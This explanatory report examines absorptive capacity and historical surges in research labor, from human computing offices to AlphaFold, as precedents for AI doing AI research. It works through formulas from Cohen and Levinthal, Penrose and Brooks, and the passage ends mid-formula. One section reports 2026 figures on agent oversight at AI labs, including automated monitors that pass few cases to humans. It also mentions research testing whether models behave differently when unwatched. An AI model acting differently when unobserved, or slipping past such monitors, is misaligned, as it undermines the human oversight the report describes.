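# Absorptive Capacity and Historical Surges in Research Labor as Precedents for AI Research Labor

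## What a surge in research labor is, and why past ones are studied

Research labor is work that produces research results, whether people or machines do it. A surge is an increase in research labor, or in the output of a research tool, that is too fast for existing routines to handle unchanged. The British codebreaking center at Bletchley Park went through one during the Second World War, when it took in thousands of recruits within a few years. Structural biologists went through another in the early 2020s, when an AI system called AlphaFold gave them predicted shapes for most catalogued proteins. Different specialists have written the histories of such episodes, mostly without treating them as one subject. The episodes share the problem of absorption, which is turning added labor or outside results into knowledge that the receiving institution relies on.

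An institution can produce more research without absorbing more of it. If a drug company's chemists test twice as many compounds while its development staff still read ten reports a month, research labor has surged but absorption has not changed. Whether growth counts as a surge depends more on its speed and the institution's starting size than on absolute numbers. Hiring ten people in a month doubles a group of ten but is routine for a company of ten thousand. An institution's existing knowledge also limits its ability to recognize and use new knowledge, which organizational researchers call absorptive capacity.

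### What can arrive

Four things can arrive suddenly: people, money, instruments and finished results.

New people bring judgment and can later train others, but they take time to become useful and occupy their colleagues in the meantime. Money has to be spent on salaries, buildings and equipment before it produces research, so a surge of money tends to become a surge of people after a delay, or a rise in wages if trained people are scarce. An instrument, such as an electronic computer, speeds up some steps of the work but not others. When an institution receives finished results, its staff don't know from experience where the work is weak, because they didn't do it.

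Real surges mix these four. In the Apollo program, Congress voted money, NASA spent it on contracts, and the contractors hired engineers. AI systems that do research don't fit neatly into any of the four either. A laboratory buys them much as it buys computing, assigns them tasks as it would staff, and gets results that no employee produced.

### Five stages, and one laboratory

An institution that receives new research labor of any kind has to divide the work, onboard the newcomers, coordinate everyone, check the output and use the results. This report uses that sequence to compare the cases that follow, but the sequence is not an established model from the study of organizations. In practice the stages overlap, and people often have to return to an early stage when problems appear in a later one.

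A hypothetical laboratory employs twenty chemists to look for better battery electrolytes, the substances that carry charge between a battery's electrodes. In January its sponsor doubles the budget, and by April the laboratory employs forty.

Until then, each chemist handled a compound from synthesis through weeks of charging tests. The newcomers cannot do that yet, and the laboratory has a limited number of test rigs. So the director has some people only prepare samples, others only run the rigs, and a few decide which compounds to try. Preparing samples is easy to split among twenty more people, but deciding what to try can hardly be split, so hiring will not speed it up much.

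Onboarding means recruiting, training and placing new workers until their work is worth more than the time and money spent on them. If each of the 20 newcomers needs five hours a week from an experienced colleague, that takes up 100 of the 800 hours the original staff work each week, so the laboratory's output may well fall in the spring before it rises.

In May, two groups prepare the same compound because only one chemist remembers what the laboratory has already tried. Relying on that chemist's memory was good enough when the laboratory had twenty people who all ate lunch together. Coordinating forty people takes a shared record, and somebody has to spend time keeping it.

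Two senior chemists then check every set of test results before anyone builds on it, and together they can check 30 sets a week. The old laboratory produced 25 sets a week and the new one produces 50, so after ten weeks 200 sets are unchecked. The director can let people use unchecked results, slow down the bench work, or move bench chemists to checking, but only those good enough to spot an error can do it.

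The results still have to reach a battery factory whose engineers can try only one new electrolyte every three months. If that rate does not change, the doubling has made no difference to any battery, even though the laboratory's counts of staff, samples and reports have all gone up. An institution's description of its own surge can mislead in the same way, because hires and experiments are easier to count than results that somebody came to rely on.

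The historical episodes differ in what arrived and in which of the stages they show most clearly.

| Episode | Dates | What arrived | Stage it shows best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human computing offices | 1790s to 1940s | People with little mathematical training | Dividing the work |
| Bletchley Park | 1939 to 1945 | People, in thousands | Onboarding |
| Wartime research contracts; Apollo | 1940 to 1945; 1961 to 1972 | Money, then people | Coordinating |
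| Scientists in military commands | 1939 to 1945 | People with outside expertise | Putting results to use |
| First electronic computers | 1945 to 1965 | An instrument | Dividing the work, between people and machines |
| AlphaFold in structural biology | From 2020 | Finished results | Putting results to use |
| Volunteer mathematics and science | From the 2000s | People outside any institution | Checking |
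| Open-source software | From the 1990s | Proposed changes from outsiders | Checking |

### AI research labor and alignment research

Past surges in research labor are of interest now because AI systems have become a new source of it. AI research labor is research done by AI systems, with or without human direction. Most of these systems are agents, which are programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it, reading the error message and trying again.

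AI companies apply much of this labor to AI itself. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research and development (R&D) into the work of research scientists and the work of research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Engineers write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding.

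Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. An alignment researcher might test whether a model behaves differently when it has signs that nobody is watching, or build a second system to monitor the first. Much of this work involves the same engineering as other AI research, so agents that help with one can help with the other. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) expresses the hope that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

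The same labor also makes alignment research more pressing. Participants in the Georgetown workshop shared two worries: people will probably oversee and understand less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress will leave them less time to notice a problem and act. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment work will keep pace. If these worries are right, AI would supply more research labor and increase the need for it at about the same time.

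### Two measurements from September 2026

The first measurement comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three sets of public figures, on how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where computing power goes. For the first set, Anthropic used a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. At AL0, the lowest level, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a human.

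Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI either collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work measured had reached AL5. "Led" here refers to AL4, where a person still sets the task. The figures come from a prototype index that Anthropic derived from internal documents and Slack messages, so they depend on how the company divides its work into tasks and grades them, and a high grade does not mean the work was good.

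The oversight figures are more relevant to the checking stage. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor screens every action before the agent executes it. Another reviews the activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The monitors look for dangerous behavior, not mistaken research, and the number reaching a human may reflect how few cases looked serious as much as how many people had time to read them. Still, humans review very little of this activity. Safety work, a broader category than alignment, used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D in a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for the part that AI drove.

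OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its headline figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, which it calculated by adding up the hours that agents ran across its research organization and dividing by eight. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total.

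eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they could replace. It does not amount to three extra researchers per employee, since an agent can spend a workday on a dead end. OpenAI's other data show where people are still needed. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Coordination also seems to have changed. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary, and it relied on an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

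Both companies were reporting on themselves. Toner and colleagues had noted in January that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* adds that METR credited most of the acceleration to AI, chiefly to AI assisting human researchers. The assessment is only partly independent, because Anthropic supplied the data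 and then redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

In METR's material, employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. The two numbers have different baselines, because the earlier period already included some help from AI, and people may overrate their own gains. But any of the five stages that did not speed up could also account for part of the gap. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and the company recognized this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as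 fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and even infinitely fast coding would only double its pace.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. METR was not confident of this, and its understanding had changed several times as more detailed information came in.

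### The call for historical cases

The idea that organization might hold back automated research predates these figures. *Building AI Research Fleets*, a January 2025 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, observes that a new technology seldom substitutes directly for what came before. Factories broke craft work into specialized, repeatable tasks rather than building mechanical craftsmen, and trading firms ended up with a mixture of bots, quantitative analysts and engineers rather than a faster digital trader. The essay's explanation is that each technology has limitations as well as strengths, and people have to rearrange their work around the limitations before they get the full benefit. Factories needed new methods of quality control and training, and trading firms needed new systems for managing risk.

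The essay's main claim follows from this. It argues that research institutions face an "institutional overhang", in which AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to organize around their weaknesses. Its recommendations include that research groups write better documentation to give AI tools context, make one person responsible for automation, and share the results of their experiments. It also encourages readers to develop case studies of earlier waves of automation, using primary sources and interviews with practitioners from the transition periods, though it grants that research automation will differ from those waves.

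The essay is thin evidence for a lag because it measures neither capabilities nor institutions and gives each analogy only a few sentences. One reader on the forum objected that the word "fleet" implies a particular design, when much of the software in finance consists of ordinary tools that help a person do a job. Another expected that the AI safety community could mostly learn from whoever automates other kinds of research, and thought grantmaking capacity was the more immediate shortage.

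The essay does not yet include the case studies. It has a reading list instead, which includes a history of research at the chemical company Du Pont, several works on algorithmic trading, articles on radiologists and lawyers, and one biologist's reaction to AlphaFold. The list doesn't cover how long each reorganization took or what went wrong.

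## Absorptive capacity: how prior knowledge limits what an organization can use

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) defined the term as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge, meaning what a firm already knows that lets it understand something new in the same area. They cited studies in which firms that did their own research made better use of other people's. Their argument challenged economists' long-held view that knowledge is nearly free to copy, so that anyone can use a firm's findings once they leak out.

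Prior knowledge can be as basic as a shared vocabulary or as advanced as familiarity with the latest results. Firms often gain it as a by-product of doing research or running a factory, and some also pay for it directly by sending staff on technical courses.

### From individual learning to organizations

People store a new fact in memory by linking it to concepts they already hold, so someone who knows more about a subject has more to link it to. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly because they already understood various programming concepts. People who stop practicing one kind of problem before they have mastered it carry little over to the next, so brief exposure is not enough. Learning is therefore cumulative, and it is hardest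 in a field where the learner knows nothing related. Broad knowledge also helps when nobody can predict where useful knowledge will come from, because it makes new information more likely to connect to something familiar.

A firm's absorptive capacity depends on its employees' capacities but is not simply their sum. A chemist may understand a competitor's result, but the firm can't benefit from it until it reaches the department that could use it, and it may have to pass through several people first. Employees also need to know who else in the firm understands a subject or could use a finding.

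Many firms rely on gatekeepers, people who follow outside work and translate it for colleagues. The role tends to appear when outside experts' knowledge is very different from that of the firm's staff. If the outside work is close to the staff's own, they can read it themselves, and a gatekeeper mainly saves them time.

Gatekeepers work less well when a field changes quickly and it is unclear which part of the firm could use a new finding. One person cannot foresee all the possible uses, so Cohen and Levinthal advise exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside work. A gatekeeper also cannot make up for colleagues who lack the background to follow the explanation. If a drug company's statistician reads about a new method and describes it well, chemists who have never fitted a statistical model still cannot judge whether it suits their data.

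When everyone in an organization shares the same specialized knowledge and language, they communicate easily with each other but may lose touch with work described in other terms. Cohen and Levinthal's ideal is partial overlap, with enough common knowledge for colleagues to understand each other and enough difference for the group to connect with many outside sources. Their example is the Japanese practice of moving research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time. They think the length matters because superficial breadth does little good.

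### Why firms cannot simply buy it

A firm that lacks absorptive capacity might try to buy it by hiring experts, paying consultants or acquiring another company. Cohen and Levinthal think this has limited success when the new knowledge has to fit in with the firm's other activities. An outside expert knows the science but not the firm's products, procedures and particular needs. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by working there and could not easily write it down. They cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff, particularly those working on processes and products. These delays are one reason rapid hiring is costly.

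### Lockout

Lockout occurs when an organization has stopped investing in a field and can no longer judge or use new work in it. Suppose a maker of mechanical calculators decides that electronics is unpromising and employs nobody who understands it. When electronics improves, the company's managers cannot tell which advances matter, so they see no reason to change their minds. If they eventually do, catching up costs more than starting early would have, because their staff must first learn everything the new work builds on.

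Every decision along the way can be reasonable given what the managers knew at the time. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that some not-invented-here behavior, in which people reject knowledge because it came from outside, may be lockout, in which the idea is too far from what the firm knows for its staff to appreciate it. They also note that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to see the value of having more.

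Their evidence for lockout is mostly illustrative. The switch from electromechanical to electronic calculators drove a number of firms out of the industry, but that alone doesn't show that they failed because they lacked knowledge. They also quote the political economist Robert Reich's fear that the chemical company Monsanto could not return to a type of silicon manufacturing after leaving it, but this was only a prediction. Still, the reasoning implies that an institution has to build knowledge of a field before a surge of results arrives, because by the time the results are obviously valuable, it may be unable to use them.

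### The model

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the core of this argument into a formula:

z = M + g(θS + T)

Here z is the technical knowledge a firm gains, M is its own research, S is its rivals' research, and θ is the share of rivals' research that leaks out. T is useful knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. The firm absorbs only a fraction g of what is available from rivals and from outside the industry, and g rises with M. A firm's own research therefore adds to its knowledge through what it discovers and by increasing how much it can learn from others.

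If M = 10, S = 40, θ = 0.5 and T = 30, the available outside knowledge is 0.5 × 40 + 30 = 50. A firm that absorbs a fifth of it gains 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20, and a firm that absorbs two fifths gains 30. If T rises to 90, the available knowledge is 110 and the two firms gain 32 and 54.

| Outside knowledge T | Gain if g = 0.2 | Gain if g = 0.4 | Benefit of the higher g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
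| 90 | 32 | 54 | 22 |

A surge outside the firm therefore makes capacity inside it more valuable. The table keeps M fixed, so the firm with the higher g must have some other advantage, such as working in a field that is easier to learn. To see how the surge affects the decision to do more research, suppose one more unit of M raises g by 0.01. That unit adds 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.5 to the firm's knowledge when T is 30, and 2.1 when T is 90.

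By the same reasoning, leaks can encourage research as well as deter it. A firm needs research of its own to benefit from its rivals' leaks, which gives it a reason to do more. Economists had seen leaks only as a deterrent, since a firm has less reason to do research if its rivals will benefit. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks can increase an industry's total research spending when learning is difficult, especially if one firm's advances do little damage to the others' profits. If anyone could use outside knowledge without expertise, g would not depend on M, and firms would lose the incentive to do research in order to learn from their rivals.

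Two later papers qualify the result. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object to the assumption that g depends only on the firm's own research and not on how much research its rivals do. In the example above, if university research triples, the firm absorbs three times as much of it without adding staff to read it, which is a generous assumption, particularly for a surge.

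Leahy and Neary's more general model allows the absorbed fraction to fall as the volume of outside research rises. One version, which they take from Kamien and Zang, makes the usable part of rivals' research equal to (1 − δ)x^δX^(1−δ), where x is the firm's own research, X is its rivals' research and δ is the difficulty of absorbing it, between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and x is 10, a firm can use 10 units when its rivals produce 40, and 20 units when they produce 160, so the absorbed fraction falls from a quarter to an eighth. But extra capacity is worth more at the higher volume, because another unit of the firm's own research adds about one unit of usable outside research, up from about half a unit.

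Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, suggest that when an organization has very little absorptive capacity, more outside knowledge may give it no additional reason to build any. In the formula, this would be a firm for which g barely rises with the first few units of M. Its first researchers would understand almost none of the outside work, so adding more of that work would make no difference. Aghion and Jaravel apply this to countries as well, and warn that those far behind the technological frontier may fall further behind as it advances.

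### What the test found

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe learning directly, so they tested a prediction about research spending. If firms do research partly to learn, more outside knowledge should raise that spending more in fields where learning is hard than in fields where it is easy.

Cohen and Levinthal used a survey in which managers of American industrial laboratories rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven sciences were to technical progress in their line of business. They combined it with Federal Trade Commission data on research spending as a percentage of sales from 1975 to 1977. The full sample covered 1,719 business units of 318 firms in 151 lines of business. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that firms find it harder to learn from basic sciences, such as physics and chemistry, than from applied ones, such as metallurgy, because basic research is aimed less closely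 at their needs.

The results fit the prediction. The single coefficient estimated for all the basic sciences was 0.189, and the one for all the applied sciences was −0.080. The difference was statistically significant. Roughly, if managers rated a basic science one point more relevant, firms in that line of business spent an additional 0.19% of sales on research, other things equal. For an applied science, they spent 0.08% of sales less. These estimates are based on 1,302 of the business units. The difference was also significant in the full sample of 1,719, which includes units that reported no research spending.

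Computer science did not fit the pattern, because it was classed as an applied science but had an effect similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field moved so fast that firms needed more research just to keep up. This explanation is consistent with their theory, but they offered it after seeing the result.

In separate estimates for four broad industries, research spending was higher where more knowledge leaked to competitors in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment. The model allows for this surprising result, though it fell just short of statistical significance under one of the estimation methods.

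### What research spending shows about learning

The test shows that firms spend as if learning matters to them, but not that any firm learned more because it spent more. Each advance may also be worth more in industries that depend on basic science, which would give firms there a reason to spend heavily even if doing research didn't help them learn from other people's work.

Causation could also run the other way. A firm that is already good at turning knowledge into products gets more out of research and so has reason to do more of it. The paper *R&D/Returns Causality* contrasts this kind of explanation, which it calls "organizational IQ", with absorptive capacity.

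Firms can also learn without a research budget. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) examined how firms in an economy that was catching up with richer ones benefited from knowledge produced by nearby firms. Established firms that did research seemed to gain only from knowledge in their own industry, while those that did none also gained from other industries. The paper concludes that the firms without research must be investing in absorptive capacity in some other way. Alternatively, much of what they picked up may not have required research to understand, since Cohen and Levinthal thought that production experience could also prepare a firm to use new ideas.

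Even firms with research budgets may learn in ways that their budgets do not measure. Lim's (2000) thesis, *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, also considers a firm's connections to outside scientists and whether it gives its own researchers a scientific environment. Two companies with the same budget could differ widely on both.

### Revisions to the theory

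Cohen and Levinthal's definition covers everything from noticing a result to selling a product based on it. Zahra and George's 2002 review, *Absorptive capacity*, divides the concept into two parts. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge. Realized capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge, by combining it with what the firm already knows and does, and then to exploit it. A company whose scientists follow every new paper but whose products never change has high potential capacity and low realized capacity. Zahra and George call the ratio of realized to potential capacity an efficiency factor.

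The distinction is useful for studying surges because the two problems need different remedies. More readers may help a laboratory that does not understand incoming results, but not one that understands them and never acts on them.

Todorova and Durisin replied in 2007, in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*, that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not the next step after it. A chemist who reads about a new compound of a familiar type can add it to what she knows. If she reads about a reaction that her theory rules out, she must change the theory to make sense of the result, and may need several attempts. On this view, some of the hardest changes happen while people are still trying to understand the knowledge, so the line between potential and realized capacity is less clear than Zahra and George made it. Todorova and Durisin also restored a separate first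 step, recognizing the value of knowledge, and drew attention to power, since influential people inside a firm can decide which knowledge it uses.

In *Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* (1998), Lane and Lubatkin proposed measuring absorptive capacity for each pair of organizations, a "student" and a "teacher", because a single measure for a firm implies that it can learn equally well from everyone. They argued that this capacity depends on how similar the two are in their knowledge, organizational structures, pay policies and habitual ways of judging problems. In research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, they found that several kinds of similarity went with more learning, and that the pairwise measure explained more of it than research spending did. An institution that is well prepared to use new results from one source can therefore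 be poorly prepared to use results from another.

### Criticisms and later evidence

Absorptive capacity became popular faster than researchers agreed on how to measure it. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, written about twenty years after the original papers, counted more than 10,000 publications citing the concept but found that, with very few exceptions, the routines that make up the capacity remained "a black box". In 2006 Lane, Koka and Pathak reviewed 289 papers from 14 journals and argued that researchers had come to take the concept for granted. *A measure of absorptive capacity* (Flatten, 2010) cites their finding that most researchers measured it with simple proxies based on research spending. Those proxies make circular reasoning easy, because a researcher can treat firms that do more research as having more capacity and then use that capacity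 to explain why they innovate.

Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2010), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers had focused mostly on tangible outcomes. Organizational design and individual employees had been relatively neglected, even though Cohen and Levinthal built their argument on both. *Absorptive capacities and economic growth in low and middle income economies* (2021) adapts the firm-level stages to countries and acknowledges that they become "related yet very different things" at the national level.

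*The capacity to innovate* (Zou, Ertug and George, 2018) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many earlier studies. The link between absorptive capacity and innovation was stronger when firms had ways of bringing staff together to share knowledge, better systems for handling it, and management support for the effort. Searching more widely for outside knowledge made no clear difference to the link. These results are consistent with the view that what happens inside an organization matters at least as much as its access to outside work.

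The link was also stronger in studies that measured capacity with surveys than in those that used archival figures such as research spending. Surveys may capture more of what the theory describes. But managers who think well of their company may rate both its learning and its innovation highly, which would exaggerate the link.

Recent work on AI also has the measurement problem. *The network advantage* (2026) studies how scientific knowledge from other regions affects AI patenting in China. It finds that privately owned Chinese firms turned this knowledge into local innovation more consistently than foreign-owned firms did, and attributes the difference to higher absorptive capacity. Ownership is a very indirect sign of capacity, and the two groups could differ in other ways that affect patenting. The study is also about firms inventing AI products, not organizations using AI to do research.

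### From outside knowledge to added labor

Cohen and Levinthal's theory is about knowledge that comes from outside an organization, but most of the surges described below brought in people or machines that then produced knowledge inside it. The formula does not cover this case because it counts the firm's own research, M, at full value. A firm that raises M from 10 to 40 gains all 30 extra units even if nobody has read the results. Under this formula, the battery laboratory in the earlier example would appear to have no problem, despite its 200 unchecked sets of test results.

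One way to extend the formula is to count the new labor separately:

z = M + hL + g(θS + T)

L is the research that the added workers or machines produce, and h is the fraction of it that the institution uses. With M = 10, L = 30, g = 0.2 and 50 units of outside knowledge, the total is 50 if the institution uses all of L and 26 if it uses a fifth. The extra term is not in either of Cohen and Levinthal's papers, and applying their theory to it requires several assumptions.

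The most important assumption is that h depends on prior related knowledge in the same way g does. This is plausible when the people who must act on a result did not produce it and have to judge it for themselves. Cohen and Levinthal describe a similar case when they include transfers between departments in a firm's absorptive capacity, since a factory manager may understand the company's own laboratory little better than a rival's. The assumption is less plausible for work that needs no expertise to check. If two clerks separately calculate the same sum and get the same answer, a supervisor can accept it without knowing much mathematics, as long as the clerks did not make the same mistake. In that case h depends more on how much checking the institution can do.

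How h changes with volume also matters. If h stays constant, doubling the labor doubles the useful output, but if a fixed number of people check the work, h falls as L grows. An older use of "absorptive capacity" fits this second case better. Leahy and Neary note that development economists used the term for the idea that higher rates of investment make new investment less productive. That idea accounts for the speed of growth, which Cohen and Levinthal's formula leaves out.

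New staff also change the fractions. They may lower h during onboarding, then raise both h and g as they learn the institution's needs, so their effect on capacity changes over time. A computer or a batch of finished results does not learn this way, though staff can learn from working with it.

Finally, some other test of use has to replace "commercial ends." A codebreaking center has no sales, but it can count the messages that commanders acted on. Use is harder to measure in basic research, because years can pass before anyone knows which results other scientists will rely on.

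## How fast a research team or a field can grow

In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, an institution gains as much from adding thirty units of research in a month as from adding them over ten years. In practice, fast growth is usually less efficient. Experienced people in an organization have limited time to train and coordinate newcomers, and researchers across a field duplicate each other's work and compete for the same jobs and money.

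### Why experienced staff limit growth

The economist Edith Penrose made this argument about firms in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers work well together partly because they have experience with each other and with the firm, which no outside hire has. New managers gain that experience by working alongside existing ones, whose time is limited. Slides posted on Organizations and Markets (2009), a blog about the economics of organizations, quote her conclusion that the number of new managers a firm can absorb depends on the managers it already has, which sets a "fundamental and inescapable limit" to how much it can expand at any one time. A firm can hire faster than that, but it will become less efficient.

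The limit applies to the rate of growth, not the final size, because this year's recruits can train next year's. Penrose wrote about managers, but her reasoning extends to anyone whose job depends on knowledge of a particular laboratory, such as which instruments drift or which old results the group no longer trusts.

The evidence comes from business expansion, not research. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* followed Japanese firms that had entered American industries. In industries with high unionization, strong global ties and much tacit knowledge, firms that grew quickly in one period grew less in the next. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* found that firms were better able to keep growing if they sent more staff from Japan or had more experience at home before they entered. Penrose's argument predicts this, since sending expatriates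 moves experienced people to where the firm needs them. But firms may also send more people to operations they already expect to do well.

### What training costs

Suppose a laboratory has 20 experienced researchers who each produce one unit of work a month, and it hires 20 newcomers. Each newcomer produces 20% of a veteran's output and takes up 40% of one veteran's time. The newcomers add 20 × 0.2 = 4 units a month but reduce the veterans' output by 20 × 0.4 = 8, so the laboratory's monthly output falls from 20 units to 16 after its staff doubles.

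In general, N veterans and n newcomers produce

N + n(p − t)

units, where p is a newcomer's productivity and t is the share of a veteran's time that each newcomer takes. Output exceeds its old level only once p is greater than t. Until then, every additional newcomer reduces it further.

Suppose that p rises by ten percentage points a month and t falls by five.

| Month | p | t | Output | Total gain or loss so far |
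|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 16 | −4 |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 19 | −5 |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 22 | −3 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 25 | +2 |

The laboratory passes its old monthly output in the third month, but it doesn't make up the lost work until the fourth. A project due in three months would do better without the newcomers, but a three-year program would clearly benefit from them. If the newcomers leave after a few months, the laboratory loses work while training them and gets little in return.

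Veterans' time also limits how many newcomers a laboratory can train at once. If each newcomer takes 40% of a veteran's time, 20 veterans can train at most 50. The veterans then do no research of their own, and the whole laboratory produces 10 units. An institution that needs to grow as fast as Bletchley Park did has to change p and t, for instance by teaching newcomers in classes instead of one at a time, or by giving them narrower jobs that they can learn sooner.

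### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) applied similar reasoning to software. His law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification. He criticized the man-month, the unit managers used to estimate jobs, because three people working for four months cost the same as twelve people working for one month but don't necessarily get the same amount done.

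In his example, three programmers are given a job estimated at four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter takes two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, 9 person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, while the other two complete 2 person-months of work. That leaves five trained people with one month and at least 7 person-months of work, so they miss the deadline.

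If the new people only needed training, adding them would still help. Five people would finish the remaining 7 person-months of work in 1.4 months, so the project would take 4.4 months instead of the five that the original three people would have needed. Adding people delays the project only if it creates more than 3 person-months of work beyond training. Brooks thought this extra work would roughly cancel the benefit, because the manager has to split a job that three people were sharing into five parts, which wastes some of what they have finished, and testing takes longer. He didn't estimate how much work this adds, though that amount determines whether the extra people help.

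Communication also takes time. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A team of three has 3 pairs and a team of four has 6. Suppose each pair needs to talk for 15 minutes a week and everyone works a 40-hour week.

| People | Pairs | Weekly hours each person spends talking | Hours left for research, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 4.75 | 705 |
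| 40 | 780 | 9.75 | 1,210 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 19.75 | 1,620 |
| 160 | 12,720 | 39.75 | 40 |

Research time peaks at about 80 people, and a team of 160 does almost nothing but talk.

Real teams avoid this by dividing the work so that most people don't need to talk to each other. If 40 people form four groups of ten, and only the group leaders talk across groups, there are 4 × 45 = 180 pairs inside the groups and 6 among the leaders. The total of 186 is slightly less than the 190 pairs in an undivided team of 20.

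This works only if each group can do its part while knowing little about the others'. Brooks's examples of perfectly divisible work are reaping wheat and picking cotton, where nobody has to consult anyone. In programming, a change to one part of a system often affects another, so people in different groups have to consult each other. Some work can't be divided at all. Much of debugging has to be done in sequence, because a programmer has to see what one fix does before trying the next, so adding programmers doesn't speed it up. Dividing a team also makes it easier for two groups to do the same work without noticing, as happened in the battery laboratory.

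### Crash programs

Even an organization with plenty of money needs time to build knowledge. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, compare a firm's know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending flows in through the tap, and know-how leaks out as it becomes obsolete. The firm can change its spending immediately, but its stock of know-how takes time to change.

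"Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage" uses the term "time compression diseconomies" for the losses from trying to build up know-how quickly. A firm that spends at a steady rate over some period gains more know-how than one that spends at twice the rate for half as long. The paper gives the example of business students, who may learn less in a one-year program than in a two-year program even if the school doubles everything except the time.

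These diseconomies raise the total cost of finishing in half the time, but don't necessarily double it. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a year for four years. Spending $20 million a year for two years also costs $40 million, but yields less. To match the slower program in two years, the laboratory must spend more than $20 million a year, or more than $40 million in total. Whether the total reaches $80 million depends on how severe the diseconomies are.

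One likely reason is that researchers choose each experiment based on the results of the last. A laboratory in a hurry starts the second experiment before the first has finished, so it pays for some work that the first result would have ruled out. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) also considers limits on how much an organization can absorb at once. Its simplified simulation can show how such a limit would raise costs, but not how large the effect is in real laboratories.

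Dierickx and Cool cite two studies from the 1960s as evidence that this is true of research, but acknowledge that it is not true of many other kinds of accumulation. Estimates from 459 oil and gas investments between 1997 and 2010 even imply that finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million on average. But building an oil platform is much more predictable than research, so this is weak evidence about crash programs in science.

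### Duplicated effort across a field

Nobody assigns work across a whole field, so several laboratories may pursue the same result. If three teams identify the same gene, their combined work produces one discovery. The repetition has some value as a check, but finding three different genes would usually be worth more.

The economist Charles Jones built this into a model of economic growth in 1995:

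new knowledge per year = δL^λA^φ

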